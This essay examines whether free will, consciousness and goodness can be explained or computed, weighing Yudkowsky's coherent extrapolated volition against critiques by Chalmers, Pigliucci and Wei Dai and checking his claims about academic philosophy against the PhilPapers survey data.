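A commenter on *Righting a Wrong Question* gives the example of a man on trial for stealing a diamond. The prosecutor says he did it of his own free will, and the defence says he is a kleptomaniac who couldn't help it. An ordinary thief and a kleptomaniac would both have left the diamond alone if they had wanted to enough, so "could have, if he wanted" doesn't distinguish them. The commenter thinks punishment is mostly about preventing more crimes. We can investigate whether prison would do that, but anyone who wants to know whether the man deserves prison will say that this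 is a different question. McCarthy left praise and blame out of his simple theory, saying that they need more structure.

I would expect Yudkowsky's defenders to answer that the feeling of freedom was the main reason for believing in liberty of indifference.

A planner like Willy would have its "reachable" marks whether or not its world was deterministic, so the marks aren't evidence about physics. That seems right, and it removes one popular argument for incompatibilism. It doesn't settle what people deserve or what physics is like. For instance, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, treats it as an open question whether some human choices are unpredictable in principle, in a way that goes beyond ordinary probability. Analyzing the word "could" won't answer that question.

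### The meta-problem of consciousness

The philosopher David Chalmers takes a similar approach to consciousness. He coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience, such as the feeling of pain. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he asks why we think there is a hard problem, and calls this question the meta-problem. Saying things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, and Chalmers thinks scientists can in principle explain behaviour by finding the mechanism that produces it. He therefore classes the meta-problem with the "easy" problems, such as explaining memory and learning.

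Chalmers's standards are close to Yudkowsky's. He wants an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, meaning it can't mention consciousness or any synonym for it. He often approaches the problem by imagining how to build a robot and asking which useful mechanisms might also make it puzzled about itself. He also objects to explanations that stop too early, such as the suggestion that any system with a model of its own mind will find itself mysterious. He points out that we also represent our own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, without being puzzled in this way. Unlike Yudkowsky, he welcomes evolutionary explanations, as long as they supplement an account of the mechanism.

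Chalmers finds versions of this strategy in Hobbes, Hume, Spinoza and Kant, and researchers are still proposing answers. Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* quotes a 2019 proposal by Andy Clark and colleagues. They suggest that the brain turns raw sensory signals into intermediate guesses, which are confident but don't fully determine what is out there. An advanced agent notices this gap, represents the guesses as something irreducibly special, and becomes puzzled by them. In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) attribute this puzzlement to our exaggerated expectation that other people, or we ourselves, could understand us perfectly.

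Chalmers doubts that any such answer will make the hard problem go away. A neuroscientist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing only your brain, but the table would still be there and would have helped cause your belief. In the same way, consciousness could help cause what we say about it, even if somebody can explain what we say without mentioning consciousness.

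Chalmers also argues more directly against strong illusionism, the view that consciousness seems to exist but doesn't. This view implies that nobody ever feels pain, but people sometimes do, so he concludes that it is false. A weaker illusionist could say that consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Chalmers replies that we would still have to explain why certain brain processes come with a feeling of pain.

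Consciousness differs from free will because explaining why people say they are in pain still seems to leave the pain itself unexplained. With free will, once we have explained why Willy reports that it could have greeted the experimenter, we have no further observation that only a truly open future would explain. Yudkowsky's phrase "feels from the inside" causes no trouble when the subject is free will, but applying it to consciousness assumes that an algorithm can feel like something, which is what the hard problem is about.

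Illusionists think that explaining our intuitions about consciousness leaves nothing further to explain. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify our continued confidence that consciousness exists once we have explained away all our intuitions about it. Dennett, in a reply that Closer to Truth quotes, says Chalmers underestimates the chance that both problems will "evaporate" once we understand what consciousness does in the brain.

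Chalmers considers strong illusionism coherent but false. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, attributes to him the common objection that illusionism contradicts itself because an illusion is itself an experience. He rejects that objection and says an illusion can be just a false judgment. For example, people think they see fine detail across their whole field of vision, but they don't.

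Illusionists point out that their theory predicts Chalmers will find it obvious that he feels pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious. He admits that he is somewhat uncomfortable with another objection, for which he cites Yudkowsky's 2008 attack on the zombie argument as a source. If we can explain people's belief in consciousness without mentioning consciousness, it looks like a lucky coincidence that the belief is true. His preferred answer is that consciousness plays the causal role in the brain processes that produce the belief, but he thinks neither side has a fully satisfactory reply yet.

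White (2021), in *Thoughts on Chalmers' "Meta-problem"*, argues that work on the meta-problem probably won't resolve the disagreement over the hard problem. Each of the main positions can explain in its own way why people report a hard problem, and White thinks we can't tell which explanation is correct without already taking a side. Yudkowsky's stopping rule doesn't resolve it either, because Chalmers still feels that something is unexplained. Under the rule, that feeling is a sign of unfinished work, but illusionists expect him to have it even after the work is finished.

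## Asking how goodness could be computed

Yudkowsky replaces the question "What is goodness made out of?" with "What algorithm would compute goodness?" because an AI builder who understood exactly why moral questions feel hard would still have to build a machine that prefers some actions to others. With free will, by contrast, explaining why people find it puzzling may be enough to end the puzzle.

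People can answer the old question without getting any better at telling good actions from bad ones. For example, someone might conclude that goodness consists of God's commands without knowing what God has commanded. To answer the new question, they would have to give a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict.

Asking how goodness could be computed can reveal gaps in a moral principle. Ian Pollock gives an example in a comment on *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), a blog post by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. "The greatest good for the greatest number" doesn't specify whether to maximise total or average welfare, which a programmer would have to know. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 8, and a policy would lead to a population of twenty with a welfare of 5 each. The total would rise from 80 to 100, while the average would fall from 8 to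 5.

Both versions compile, so the programmer can't use the compile test to choose between them. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that asking about algorithms "doesn't solve the question" but puts it in a practical setting, and that claiming more would be greedy reductionism. An example would be declaring that goodness is total welfare because totals are easy to compute.

Pigliucci objected to Pollock that if "algorithm" covers any clear procedure for making a choice, the word adds only "a patina of pseudo-rigor". Pigliucci has a point about this example, since moral philosophers were already comparing total and average happiness in the nineteenth century. Trying to write code is more useful to people who wouldn't otherwise have noticed that they had to choose between the two.

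A programmer also has to know what would make the algorithm's answers correct. In a society of slave owners, a program that perfectly predicted which actions people call good would have labeled slavery good. If the slave owners were wrong, the program wasn't computing goodness, and we need an account of what they were wrong about.

### Five apples and the number six

Yudkowsky's account starts in *Mixed Reference* (2012) with two piles of apples on a table, one of two apples and one of three. Multiplying the number of apples in one pile by the number in the other gives six. This is true, although the table holds only five apples and there is no "six" anywhere in the physical universe. It isn't a truth of pure mathematics either, because somebody could make it false by taking an apple away.

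The statement depends on a physical fact and a logical one. The physical fact is that there are piles of two and three apples, which we know about because light from the apples reaches our eyes. The logical fact is that two times three is six, which follows from the axioms of arithmetic whatever is on the table. Yudkowsky describes this as running a logical function over the physical universe. Apples don't have to be fundamental, because we only need a rule for which arrangements of particles count as apples and a way to count them without counting any twice.

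He thinks every meaningful statement can eventually be reduced to a mixture of physical and logical facts, though he warns that the reduction can take a lot of work. Five days later, in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he applied the idea to fairness. Three people find a pie that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should get a third each, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy and says that in a case this simple, fairness is the procedure of dividing things equally. The physical facts are one pie and three people, and the procedure returns a third each.

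He rejects Xannon's definition as circular. It still gives an answer in this case, because we can average the three proposals, including Xannon's own, and solve the resulting equation. Zaire gets two thirds and the others get a sixth each. But this works only because Zaire and Yancy have definite views of their own. If all three adopted Xannon's definition, every division would satisfy it, and they would have no way to choose one.

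Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has defined "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky replies that any conversation needs something like axioms to establish what it is about. A person who uses the word "number" for triangles is talking about a different subject, not making a mistake about numbers. Likewise, Zaire wants something other than equal division and isn't mistaken about what equal division is. In harder cases, people may not know whether they mean different things by a word, share a definition but apply it incorrectly, or are wrong about a physical fact, such as how many pies there are.

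Yudkowsky argues that goodness is logical, not physical, by adapting a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it? If a stone tablet somewhere made things right or wrong, somebody could make it right to kill babies by carving a new tablet. We can't imagine any physical change having that effect, so Yudkowsky concludes that rightness must be logical.

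That conclusion follows only if every fact is physical or logical. Philosophers who think that goodness is a third, irreducible kind of fact can also say that nobody could change it with a chisel. When a reader of *Mixed Reference* asked why there should be exactly two kinds, Yudkowsky answered that physics and logic are both "crisp" and that none of the proposed additions are. This is a good reason to try to manage with two kinds, but it doesn't prove that we can.

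### The function behind "right"

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky described a rule for "right" that is much longer than a rule for dividing a pie. The description builds on his account of planning. A planner can work forwards, marking states as "reachable", and it can also work backwards from its goal. If a child is tied to a railway track and flipping a switch would stop the train, the planner marks flipping the switch as something it should do. If a string flips the switch and a button pulls the string, it also marks pulling the string and pressing the button. When the forward and backward marks meet, the planner has a plan.

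In a machine built only to save children, the backward mark would mean "leads to the child living". In a person, Yudkowsky says, "should" stands for an enormous computation that depends on whether everyone survived, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the moral arguments that would change the person's mind. Our present values therefore only approximate what we would value if we had heard all the arguments, as far as that has a coherent answer.

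This means the slave owners could have been mistaken about what is good, since they may have been computing the same function as us and getting the wrong result.

Yudkowsky also insists that "right" doesn't mean "whatever the speaker wants at the moment". If somebody slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because "right" refers to the computation you use now, not to whatever is in your head after the pill. He compares rightness to the remainder when we divide a number of objects by five. A group of 17 objects has a remainder of 2, although the objects carry no physical label with that number. Creatures whose brains worked out remainders automatically might well imagine such a label.

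The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to any definition of goodness on the grounds that, whatever we say goodness is, we can still sensibly ask whether that thing is really good. Yudkowsky expects people to have this doubt even about the correct function. They can't read their own source code, so they wouldn't recognise a written description of it as the thing they use to make moral judgements.

If he is right, the feeling Moore described isn't evidence against his theory. But people would have the same feeling about an incorrect function, so a programmer building an AI with two candidate functions couldn't identify the correct one by checking which left no doubt.

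### Coherent extrapolated volition and the compile test

Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that nobody can write down the function. His proposal for building an AI anyway came before the theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further together. The AI should then act where those wishes agree.

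His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. If Fred thinks there is a 70% chance that it is in A, and we score a diamond as 1 and an empty box as 0, his expected score is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so he picks A. If we replace his belief with the truth, the scores become 0 and 1, and he picks B. A beginner could program this step in a few lines, because the model of Fred stores his beliefs separately from his wants, but the rest of the definition is harder.

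| Part of the definition | Yudkowsky's example or explanation | Could a programmer write it from his account? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was | Yes, for a model with separate beliefs and wants. A brain doesn't come with them labelled |
| Thought faster | With another week, you would find an easier way to reach a banana | Yes, for a planner that can search for longer. He also includes thinking smarter, which is less clear |
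| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody | No. A programmer would need a rule for which of Fred's wishes should change the others |
| Had grown up farther together | People influence one another as they mature | No. Some influences may not be worth including, and he gives no rule for choosing |
| Wishes cohere | A strong preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60% | Only the arithmetic |
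| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Fred's wishes help decide which of his desires should count | No. A program could search for a rule that approves of itself, but might find several or none |

The formula in the row about coherence lacks two things a program would need, although it looks finished. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 have a preference of strength 1, halved because it is confused, and 10 have an opposing preference of strength 5. The totals are 30 and 50, so the minority wins. Yudkowsky gives no common scale for the strength of different people's wishes and no reason for halving the confused ones. He does define "muddle" (such as wanting a banana only if you don't get one), "spread" (for wishes that can't be predicted) and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated wishes to you), but he calls all three "ad hoc" and expects to replace them.

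The largest gap is the procedure that turns facts about Fred's brain into his extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky calls it "the dynamic" and says it does "something complicated". He knows that the name explains nothing, and points out that we could give the same name to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. He says openly which part is missing, so he hasn't failed to engage with the problem as he accuses modal logicians of doing. But the proposal still fails the compile test, because nobody could program the dynamic from his description.

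Yudkowsky never expected anyone to write the computation by hand. He thought trying to write it as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and wanted to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it. Modern chess programs also learn to score positions, but their programmers can check what the programs learned by seeing whether they win games. Programmers would have no comparable way to check whether an AI had extrapolated Fred's wishes correctly.

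Some of the safety rules would be easy to program if the measurements they depend on existed. The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. When people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would leave the problem and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

June Ku has since tried to write the code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, says the aim is to give an AI the concepts it needs to determine, and do, what we should program it to do. The program takes causal models of the world and the brains in it and works out which decision algorithm, with its beliefs and preferences, each brain runs. Ku invited readers to name any function in the code that nobody knows how to compute, and knew of only one: Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program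 that produces a given output, which could be replaced by an approximation. If that is correct, Ku got much further on the compile test than Yudkowsky did in 2004. The program would still need a detailed causal model of a human brain, and compiling doesn't show that it would find what people really would want.

### What makes the function moral

In the first comment on *The Meaning of Right*, Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky for a summary and pointed out that "arguments that would sway us" could mean two things. If it means arguments that would change what we do, then morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. If it means arguments that would only make us agree that an act is "moral", then Yudkowsky has used the word "moral" to define morality and still has to explain what we would be agreeing to.

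Yudkowsky answered that he preferred to write first and summarise afterwards. He also said that we need a separate word for the social values we expect others to share, because other values sometimes outweigh them when we decide what to do. This suggests that he accepted Hanson's first reading and was using "right" for everything that would motivate us. If so, the function is moral only in the sense that it would guide us if we were fully informed. Many people would ask why they should call that morality when the guidance is selfish.

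The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that people couldn't disagree about morality on this view. If Bob says abortion is wrong, he is talking about Bob's function, and Sally can't dispute what Bob's function forbids. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that she can, because Bob doesn't know everything his function implies. A Turing machine with six states and two symbols can write more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, so even a tiny specification can have consequences nobody could guess by looking at it. Bob might have false beliefs about fetuses, or his upbringing might be influencing him in ways he would reject if he noticed.

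That explains how Bob can be wrong about his own morality. Sally can disagree with him only if they have the same function, or nearly the same one. Yudkowsky thinks people should assume they do until they have evidence against it, because human brains are so alike. He reserves the assumption of a different function for minds such as a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It wouldn't be wrong about morality, because it wouldn't be computing morality, and no moral argument would persuade it.

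A reader of *The Meaning of Right* doubted that humans are alike enough. Even if Bob and Sally were both fully informed, Bob's function might reduce to satisfying as many preferences as possible and Sally's to following rules that everyone could adopt. Yudkowsky would then have no neutral grounds for calling either function better. Whether people differ this much is an empirical question, and his appeal to similar brains doesn't settle it.

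### Pigliucci on where the axioms come from

In 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that moral judgement is "logic all the way down". Pigliucci agreed with him about the pie and the stone tablet, but thought this went too far. Logic needs axioms, and "life is better than paperclips" is not an axiom of logic. Pigliucci thought Yudkowsky had "sneaked in" this assumption, which really comes from the biology of conscious social animals.

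Pollock replied that Yudkowsky and Pigliucci disagreed less than Pigliucci supposed. He argued that biology explains why humans care about the function they call morality and not about the one that counts paperclips. Yudkowsky could accept that and still say that the function's outputs are logical facts, just as a calculator's history explains why it does arithmetic but doesn't make 2 + 3 equal 5. Yudkowsky had already said that logical facts affect the world only when some part of the world computes them. Pigliucci didn't see how Yudkowsky could consistently say this after claiming that morality was entirely a matter of logic.

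Pollock's reading fits Yudkowsky's text better, but Yudkowsky and Pigliucci still disagree. Yudkowsky would say that if humans had evolved to enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong, and those humans would be computing something other than rightness. Pigliucci thinks that morality is a contingent concept for contingent beings and has no essence in the way numbers do. Both views have much the same practical consequence for an AI builder, who has to study humans to find out which function to use.

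Pigliucci also argued that algorithms are the wrong tool, since no program can list all and only the truths of number theory, let alone of ethics. People face the same limit if human thought is computable, as Yudkowsky assumes. An AI wouldn't have to derive every moral truth to judge as well as the wisest people do.

### Wei Dai on the order of arguments

*Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Wei Dai's reply to the same post, raises a more damaging objection. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they know that nobody can prove the opposite in it, but moral reasoning has no such check. Dai suggests that people might reach entirely different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order or while in a different mood. For all we know, somebody thinking about fairness is taking "a random walk" from one conclusion to the next.

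Suppose a woman would become a vegetarian if she heard argument A before argument B, but would keep eating meat if she heard B first. "What she would value if she heard all the arguments" then has two answers. A programmer would have to choose an order, and that choice would determine what was right for her. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal partly allows for this, because an AI that found both answers should count the difference between them as "spread" and decline to guess. But if most moral questions were like this, the AI could do very little.

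Pigliucci thought Dai's evidence was weak because people also dispute climate change and evolution, which are matters of fact. His reply answers an argument from disagreement, but it doesn't address the order of arguments, which can be a problem even for someone who disagrees with nobody.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't claim to have given morality an "effective description". In his moral arguments, he appeals to reasons he hopes his readers share, rather than starting from axioms. He claims only that those reasons have an effective description, and that any idealised version of them would have one too. Dai answered that this claim is too weak if it means that some algorithm describes how people think about morality, since the same is true of literary criticism. If it means that people's reasons form a consistent set of axioms, it is too strong, because nobody knows enough to say so.

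Dai then applied what amounts to the compile test to Yudkowsky's theory, which contains moral arguments, implicit reasons for action, effective descriptions of those reasons, and a final utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). He asked what type of object each of these is, and which "controlling algorithm" turns the arguments and reasons into the utility function. He said that decision theory also has unfinished parts, but that researchers have specified how they connect.

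A commenter called RobbBB defended Yudkowsky with a comparison to the Pythagoreans, the ancient Greek school that argued over numbers without defining them carefully. Their confusion didn't stop later mathematicians from making arithmetic precise. Dai accepted that someone might do the same for morality. He pointed out that we can expect the correct decision theory to be fairly simple, which helps people recognise it. Human values are probably complicated, so the right description of them would be harder to recognise.

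In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), Dai listed six theories that he thought might be true, but was uncertain which of them was. The first directly contradicts Yudkowsky. There may be facts about which preferences one ought to have, and most species that build civilisations across galaxies may discover them. Intelligent beings would then mostly want similar things, and paperclip maximisers would be rare. Yudkowsky thinks that minds can have any coherent goal, so he doesn't expect moral arguments to persuade them all. Dai's suggestion is compatible with that view because it requires only that most advanced minds find the facts.

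### How a metaethical theory changes the AI

Dai's uncertainty matters to engineers because different metaethical theories call for different AI designs. He explains this in the comments on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), a post against deploying contested philosophy in important systems. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, Dai says, aligning an AI with human values would be pointless, and we should instead design one that can discover moral truths and follow them. But building that AI would be disastrous if realism is false, because it would search for truths that don't exist and nothing in its design would make it give weight to what people want.

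Noncognitivists think that moral statements express attitudes and aren't true or false. Dai takes this to mean that people can't be mistaken about their values, so an AI could follow those values without helping anyone examine them. But if people can be mistaken, they would need an AI that helps them think, because one that only followed their values would carry out their moral errors with great power.

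Yudkowsky's theory leads to a third design, in which the AI looks for the values people would reach by reflection. This might also work if realism is true, provided better-informed humans would discover the moral truths. If they wouldn't, the AI would miss those truths. Yudkowsky wouldn't regard that as a failure. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, he would have no moral reason to obey it. A realist could answer that this is the kind of confidence Dai worries about.

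Dai thinks many alignment researchers make such a choice without noticing. In *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft he posted as a comment on LessWrong, he says they tend to imagine an AI helping someone like themselves, who doubts their own values and wants to examine them carefully. An AI could keep such a person safe, provide resources and leave the philosophy to them. Dai says most people aren't like that, and that competition for status can push their values to extremes. His example is respect for parents in China, which intensified until people admired someone for cutting off some of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. He fears that giving godlike power to people whose values drift like this could be as catastrophic as a takeover by a misaligned AI.

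One reader who rejects moral realism shared this fear. The reader doubted that moral reflection has a single correct result, but thought that some ways of reflecting are certainly bad, and expected things to go poorly if everyone simply used their own AI to reflect. So a designer can reject realism without building an AI that accepts people's current values unchanged. A truth-seeking AI wouldn't necessarily be safe even if realism were true. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would also have to be motivated by the moral truths it discovered, and those truths would have to include a duty to preserve human life.

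## Setting academic philosophy aside

Yudkowsky thinks it won't work for AI builders to turn to academic philosophers for an account of goodness. He argued in 2016 that their profession rewards them for disputes that never end, that they haven't accepted that the universe is purely physical, and that few of them check whether a program could use their terms.

### The case against the profession

Philosophers need publications, and a question that stays open can supply them for a whole career. Yudkowsky repeats someone else's remark that an unsolvable problem is, for academic philosophy, "like a biscuit bag that never runs out of biscuits". He thinks this encourages philosophers to keep defending unlikely possibilities that an engineer would drop.

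He thinks one of those possibilities is that the world contains more than particle fields and the things they make up, and that this has done particular damage in metaethics. He says most metaethical theories concern moral properties that are irreducible or non-natural, meaning that they lie outside the world science describes. "Only a few philosophers" attempt metaethics for a natural, reducible universe, and even they have to keep defending that universe when they could be working out the details needed to compute goodness.

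Yudkowsky also says that many philosophers don't aim for concepts that would pass the compile test and have never learned to recognise them.

Muehlhauser's *Philosophy* had made a similar case in 2011, with a longer list of causes. He thought the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein had convinced many philosophers that their subject is supposed to be useless. He reported that the philosopher Michael Bishop often heard colleagues complain that his 2004 book was too useful. He also thought journals favour established topics, so a philosopher would find it easier to publish on the role of intuition in an old puzzle about defining knowledge than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself.

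Muehlhauser recommended a milder approach than Yudkowsky. He saw some value in philosophers who keep arguing for atheism and reductionism, because he had been a fundamentalist Christian until he read some of them. He praised Bostrom and Dennett as mainstream philosophers whose work was good and new. He found only about 5% of philosophy useful, but he wanted people to seek it out. He advised asking someone who knows the literature what the standard positions on a problem are, and reading whichever works seem really useful.

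### The PhilPapers surveys

We can check some of these charges against two surveys that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) describes the first, which had 30 multiple-choice questions and ran in late 2009. Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 931 (47%) completed it.

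*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes the second survey, from late 2020. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. They repeated the 30 original questions and added 70 more. To measure change since 2009, they looked separately at the 648 respondents who worked at 100 departments similar to those in the first survey. Both surveys lean heavily towards English-language analytic philosophy, but so does the philosophy Yudkowsky was criticising.

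The question closest to his complaint about a physical universe is whether minds are wholly physical, a view called physicalism about the mind. Another is about morality. Naturalist realists think moral facts exist and are part of the natural world, while non-naturalists think they exist but aren't part of it.

The surveys also include Newcomb's problem, which matters to anyone designing a machine that makes choices. A very reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. If it is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Those who favor taking both reply that the million is already there or it isn't, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than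 taking the closed box alone. Yudkowsky favors taking only the closed box.

The last column of this table comes from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the official summary of the 2020 answers. All figures are percentages of philosophers who accept or lean towards a view.

| View | 2009, 99 departments | 2020, similar departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
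| Non-physicalism about the mind | 27.1 | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| Naturalist moral realism | not asked | no figure | 31.6 |
| Moral non-naturalism | not asked | no figure | 26.6 |
| Newcomb: take two boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Newcomb: take one box | 21.3 | 20.1 | 31.2 |

Unlike the other two columns, the last column leaves out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue. This is the main reason both Newcomb figures are higher there. Of the 1,785 respondents, 714 gave no view on Newcomb's problem for one of those reasons.

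Yudkowsky is right that the profession hasn't accepted a purely physical universe. Physicalists are the largest group, but almost a third of the 2020 respondents reject physicalism about the mind. Philosophers slightly overestimated the agreement in 2009, when Bourget and Chalmers also asked people to predict the survey results. The 216 who replied from the target departments predicted 72% physicalism on average, but the actual figure was 68% (both figures exclude "other" answers).

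### Whether philosophers are converging

Philosophers' views barely changed between the surveys. At similar departments, physicalism gained 0.9 percentage points in eleven years. That change is too small to call a trend, but at that rate physicalism would take about four centuries to reach 90%. On Newcomb's problem, the two-boxers' lead grew from ten points to eleven. Among people who took both surveys, Bourget and Chalmers found that most views gained or lost less than two points. They take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

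Philosophers agree about some things. In a 2009 survey, atheism, scientific realism and compatibilism about free will each had support from about 70% or more of the respondents who picked one of the listed answers. So Yudkowsky agrees with most academic philosophers about free will, which is his best worked example.

The surveys can't show whether incentives caused the lack of movement. Physicists and biologists need publications too, and they converge, so the pressure to publish can't be the whole explanation. A reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested another, which is that people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody finds out how to investigate it, as happened with the motion of the planets. If so, a list of philosophical questions will always consist mostly of unsettled ones, however well philosophers do their work.

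Tyrrell McAllister, who commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 post against modal logics, offered a third explanation: philosophers do see the need to explain their basic terms, but can't agree on what would count as an explanation. He thought building a working AI might be the only way to win that argument, so he told Yudkowsky he was ignoring the profession's consensus by about the right amount. I find this more convincing than the biscuit bag explanation because it gives an engineer the same reason not to wait without requiring philosophers to prefer their problems unsolved.

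### Metaethics for a natural universe

The 2020 figures contradict the claim that only a few philosophers do metaethics for a natural universe. Naturalist realism was the most popular answer to the question about morality, five points ahead of non-naturalism. Another 10.6% chose expressivism, on which moral statements express attitudes, and 5.3% chose error theory, on which all moral claims are false. Neither view requires anything non-natural. Constructivists made up 20.8%. They think moral truths depend in some way on the attitudes or agreement of people who make moral judgements, and many of them don't need anything non-natural either.

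Only some respondents answered this question, and many of them had volunteered for extra questions, so Bourget and Chalmers also calculated results for people who were assigned it. After they corrected for gender and specialism, naturalist realism still led by 27.5% to 24.4%, with people who skipped the question included in the totals.

Among philosophers who picked a listed view, 39.2% of metaethicists accepted non-naturalism, compared with 28.5% of everyone else. Yudkowsky could argue that the specialists' views matter most, but most of them still didn't accept it. Philosophers change their views slowly, so the naturalists probably didn't all appear between 2016, when Yudkowsky wrote, and 2020.

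The word "reducible" gives Yudkowsky a better defence. Some naturalists think that goodness is part of nature but that nobody can define it in simpler terms, and they would be little help to a programmer. The survey doesn't separate them from naturalists who expect a reduction. Even a philosopher who expects one may never have tried to write it as a procedure. So Yudkowsky may well be right that few philosophers work on computing goodness, but the reason isn't a shortage of philosophers who believe in a natural universe.

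### Specialists and precision

Decision theorists are less likely than other philosophers to agree with Yudkowsky on Newcomb's problem. Excluding "other" answers, 22.7% of decision theorists take one box, compared with 46.1% of non-specialists. Only 48 respondents listed decision theory as a specialism, so the 22.7% figure is rough, but the gap is large. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, asks why academic decision theorists and those on LessWrong disagree so much.

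Someone who normally trusts experts should find Yudkowsky's disagreement with decision theorists uncomfortable. None of his three charges explains it very well. Decision theorists already work in mathematics, and "take both boxes" is as easy to program as "take one". He needs a separate argument that they have the wrong theory, and he has spent much of his career trying to provide one.

In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 55.5% counted formal philosophy among the most useful methods, but 70.9% said the same of conceptual analysis. Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask whether philosophers check that a program could use their terms. Support for formal philosophy doesn't show that they do, because a formal theory can still contain terms that nobody can compute.

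Some philosophers seem to have noticed the problem themselves. Timothy Williamson, a prominent British philosopher, published "Must Do Better" in 2006, two years before Yudkowsky's attack on modal logics. According to *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (Restall, 2025), Williamson wants philosophers to prefer precision to profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions, and accept constraints from other disciplines. Yudkowsky asks for something similar, although a model can make predictions without specifying how to build a machine.

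Restall, a logician at St Andrews, likes much of this but thinks Williamson's own results show a danger. Williamson has concluded that we know all necessary truths and that everything that exists had to exist. Restall blames these conclusions on an unusual view of logic and semantics that Williamson relies on. If Restall is right, Williamson made his theories precise and still went wrong, just as a chess program can compile and still play badly.

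### "Show us"

When Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky to "show us" something better, he meant a whole tradition, not just a few good results. Yudkowsky said his remarks were mainly for philosophers who wanted to know why he was ignoring their work on metaethics. He told them that an AI researcher needs accounts of how mental things reduce to non-mental things. Some philosophers might have produced such accounts, he said, but that didn't help him if he had to search all of philosophy to find them. He did look up the standard arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy when he had to explain something.

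This argument is about the effort of finding useful work, and it is easier to defend than the claim that philosophers have nothing to offer. If Muehlhauser's figure of 5% is right, someone who picked papers at random would read about twenty for each useful one. Another commenter accepted that most philosophy, like most of everything, is worthless, but asked how sure Yudkowsky was that the good tenth wasn't worth looking for. The commenter also thought anyone who arrives at a standard argument by a new route should still have to answer the standard objections.

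A ruder commenter, signing as "J.", challenged Yudkowsky to publish a paper on a subject like moral realism or reductionism in a good philosophy journal, such as *Mind* or *Ethics*. J. predicted that Yudkowsky would fail and promised to regard him as "a very smart crank" until he succeeded. MIRI's ideas about decision theory later appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the best in the field, though in a paper by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

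The obvious reply to J. is that journals are part of what Yudkowsky is criticizing. If they reward the wrong things, a rejection is weak evidence that the work is bad. But someone could defend bad work the same way. Anyone who doesn't accept academic philosophers' judgment needs another way to find mistakes, and alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error.

### The dispute over zombies

Yudkowsky's critics often cite his 2008 attack on the zombie argument as an example of such a mistake. Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine zombies, physical duplicates of us that have no experience, and that they are therefore possible. If they are, experience must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard term for this position is "epiphenomenalism", the view that experience has no effect on anything physical.

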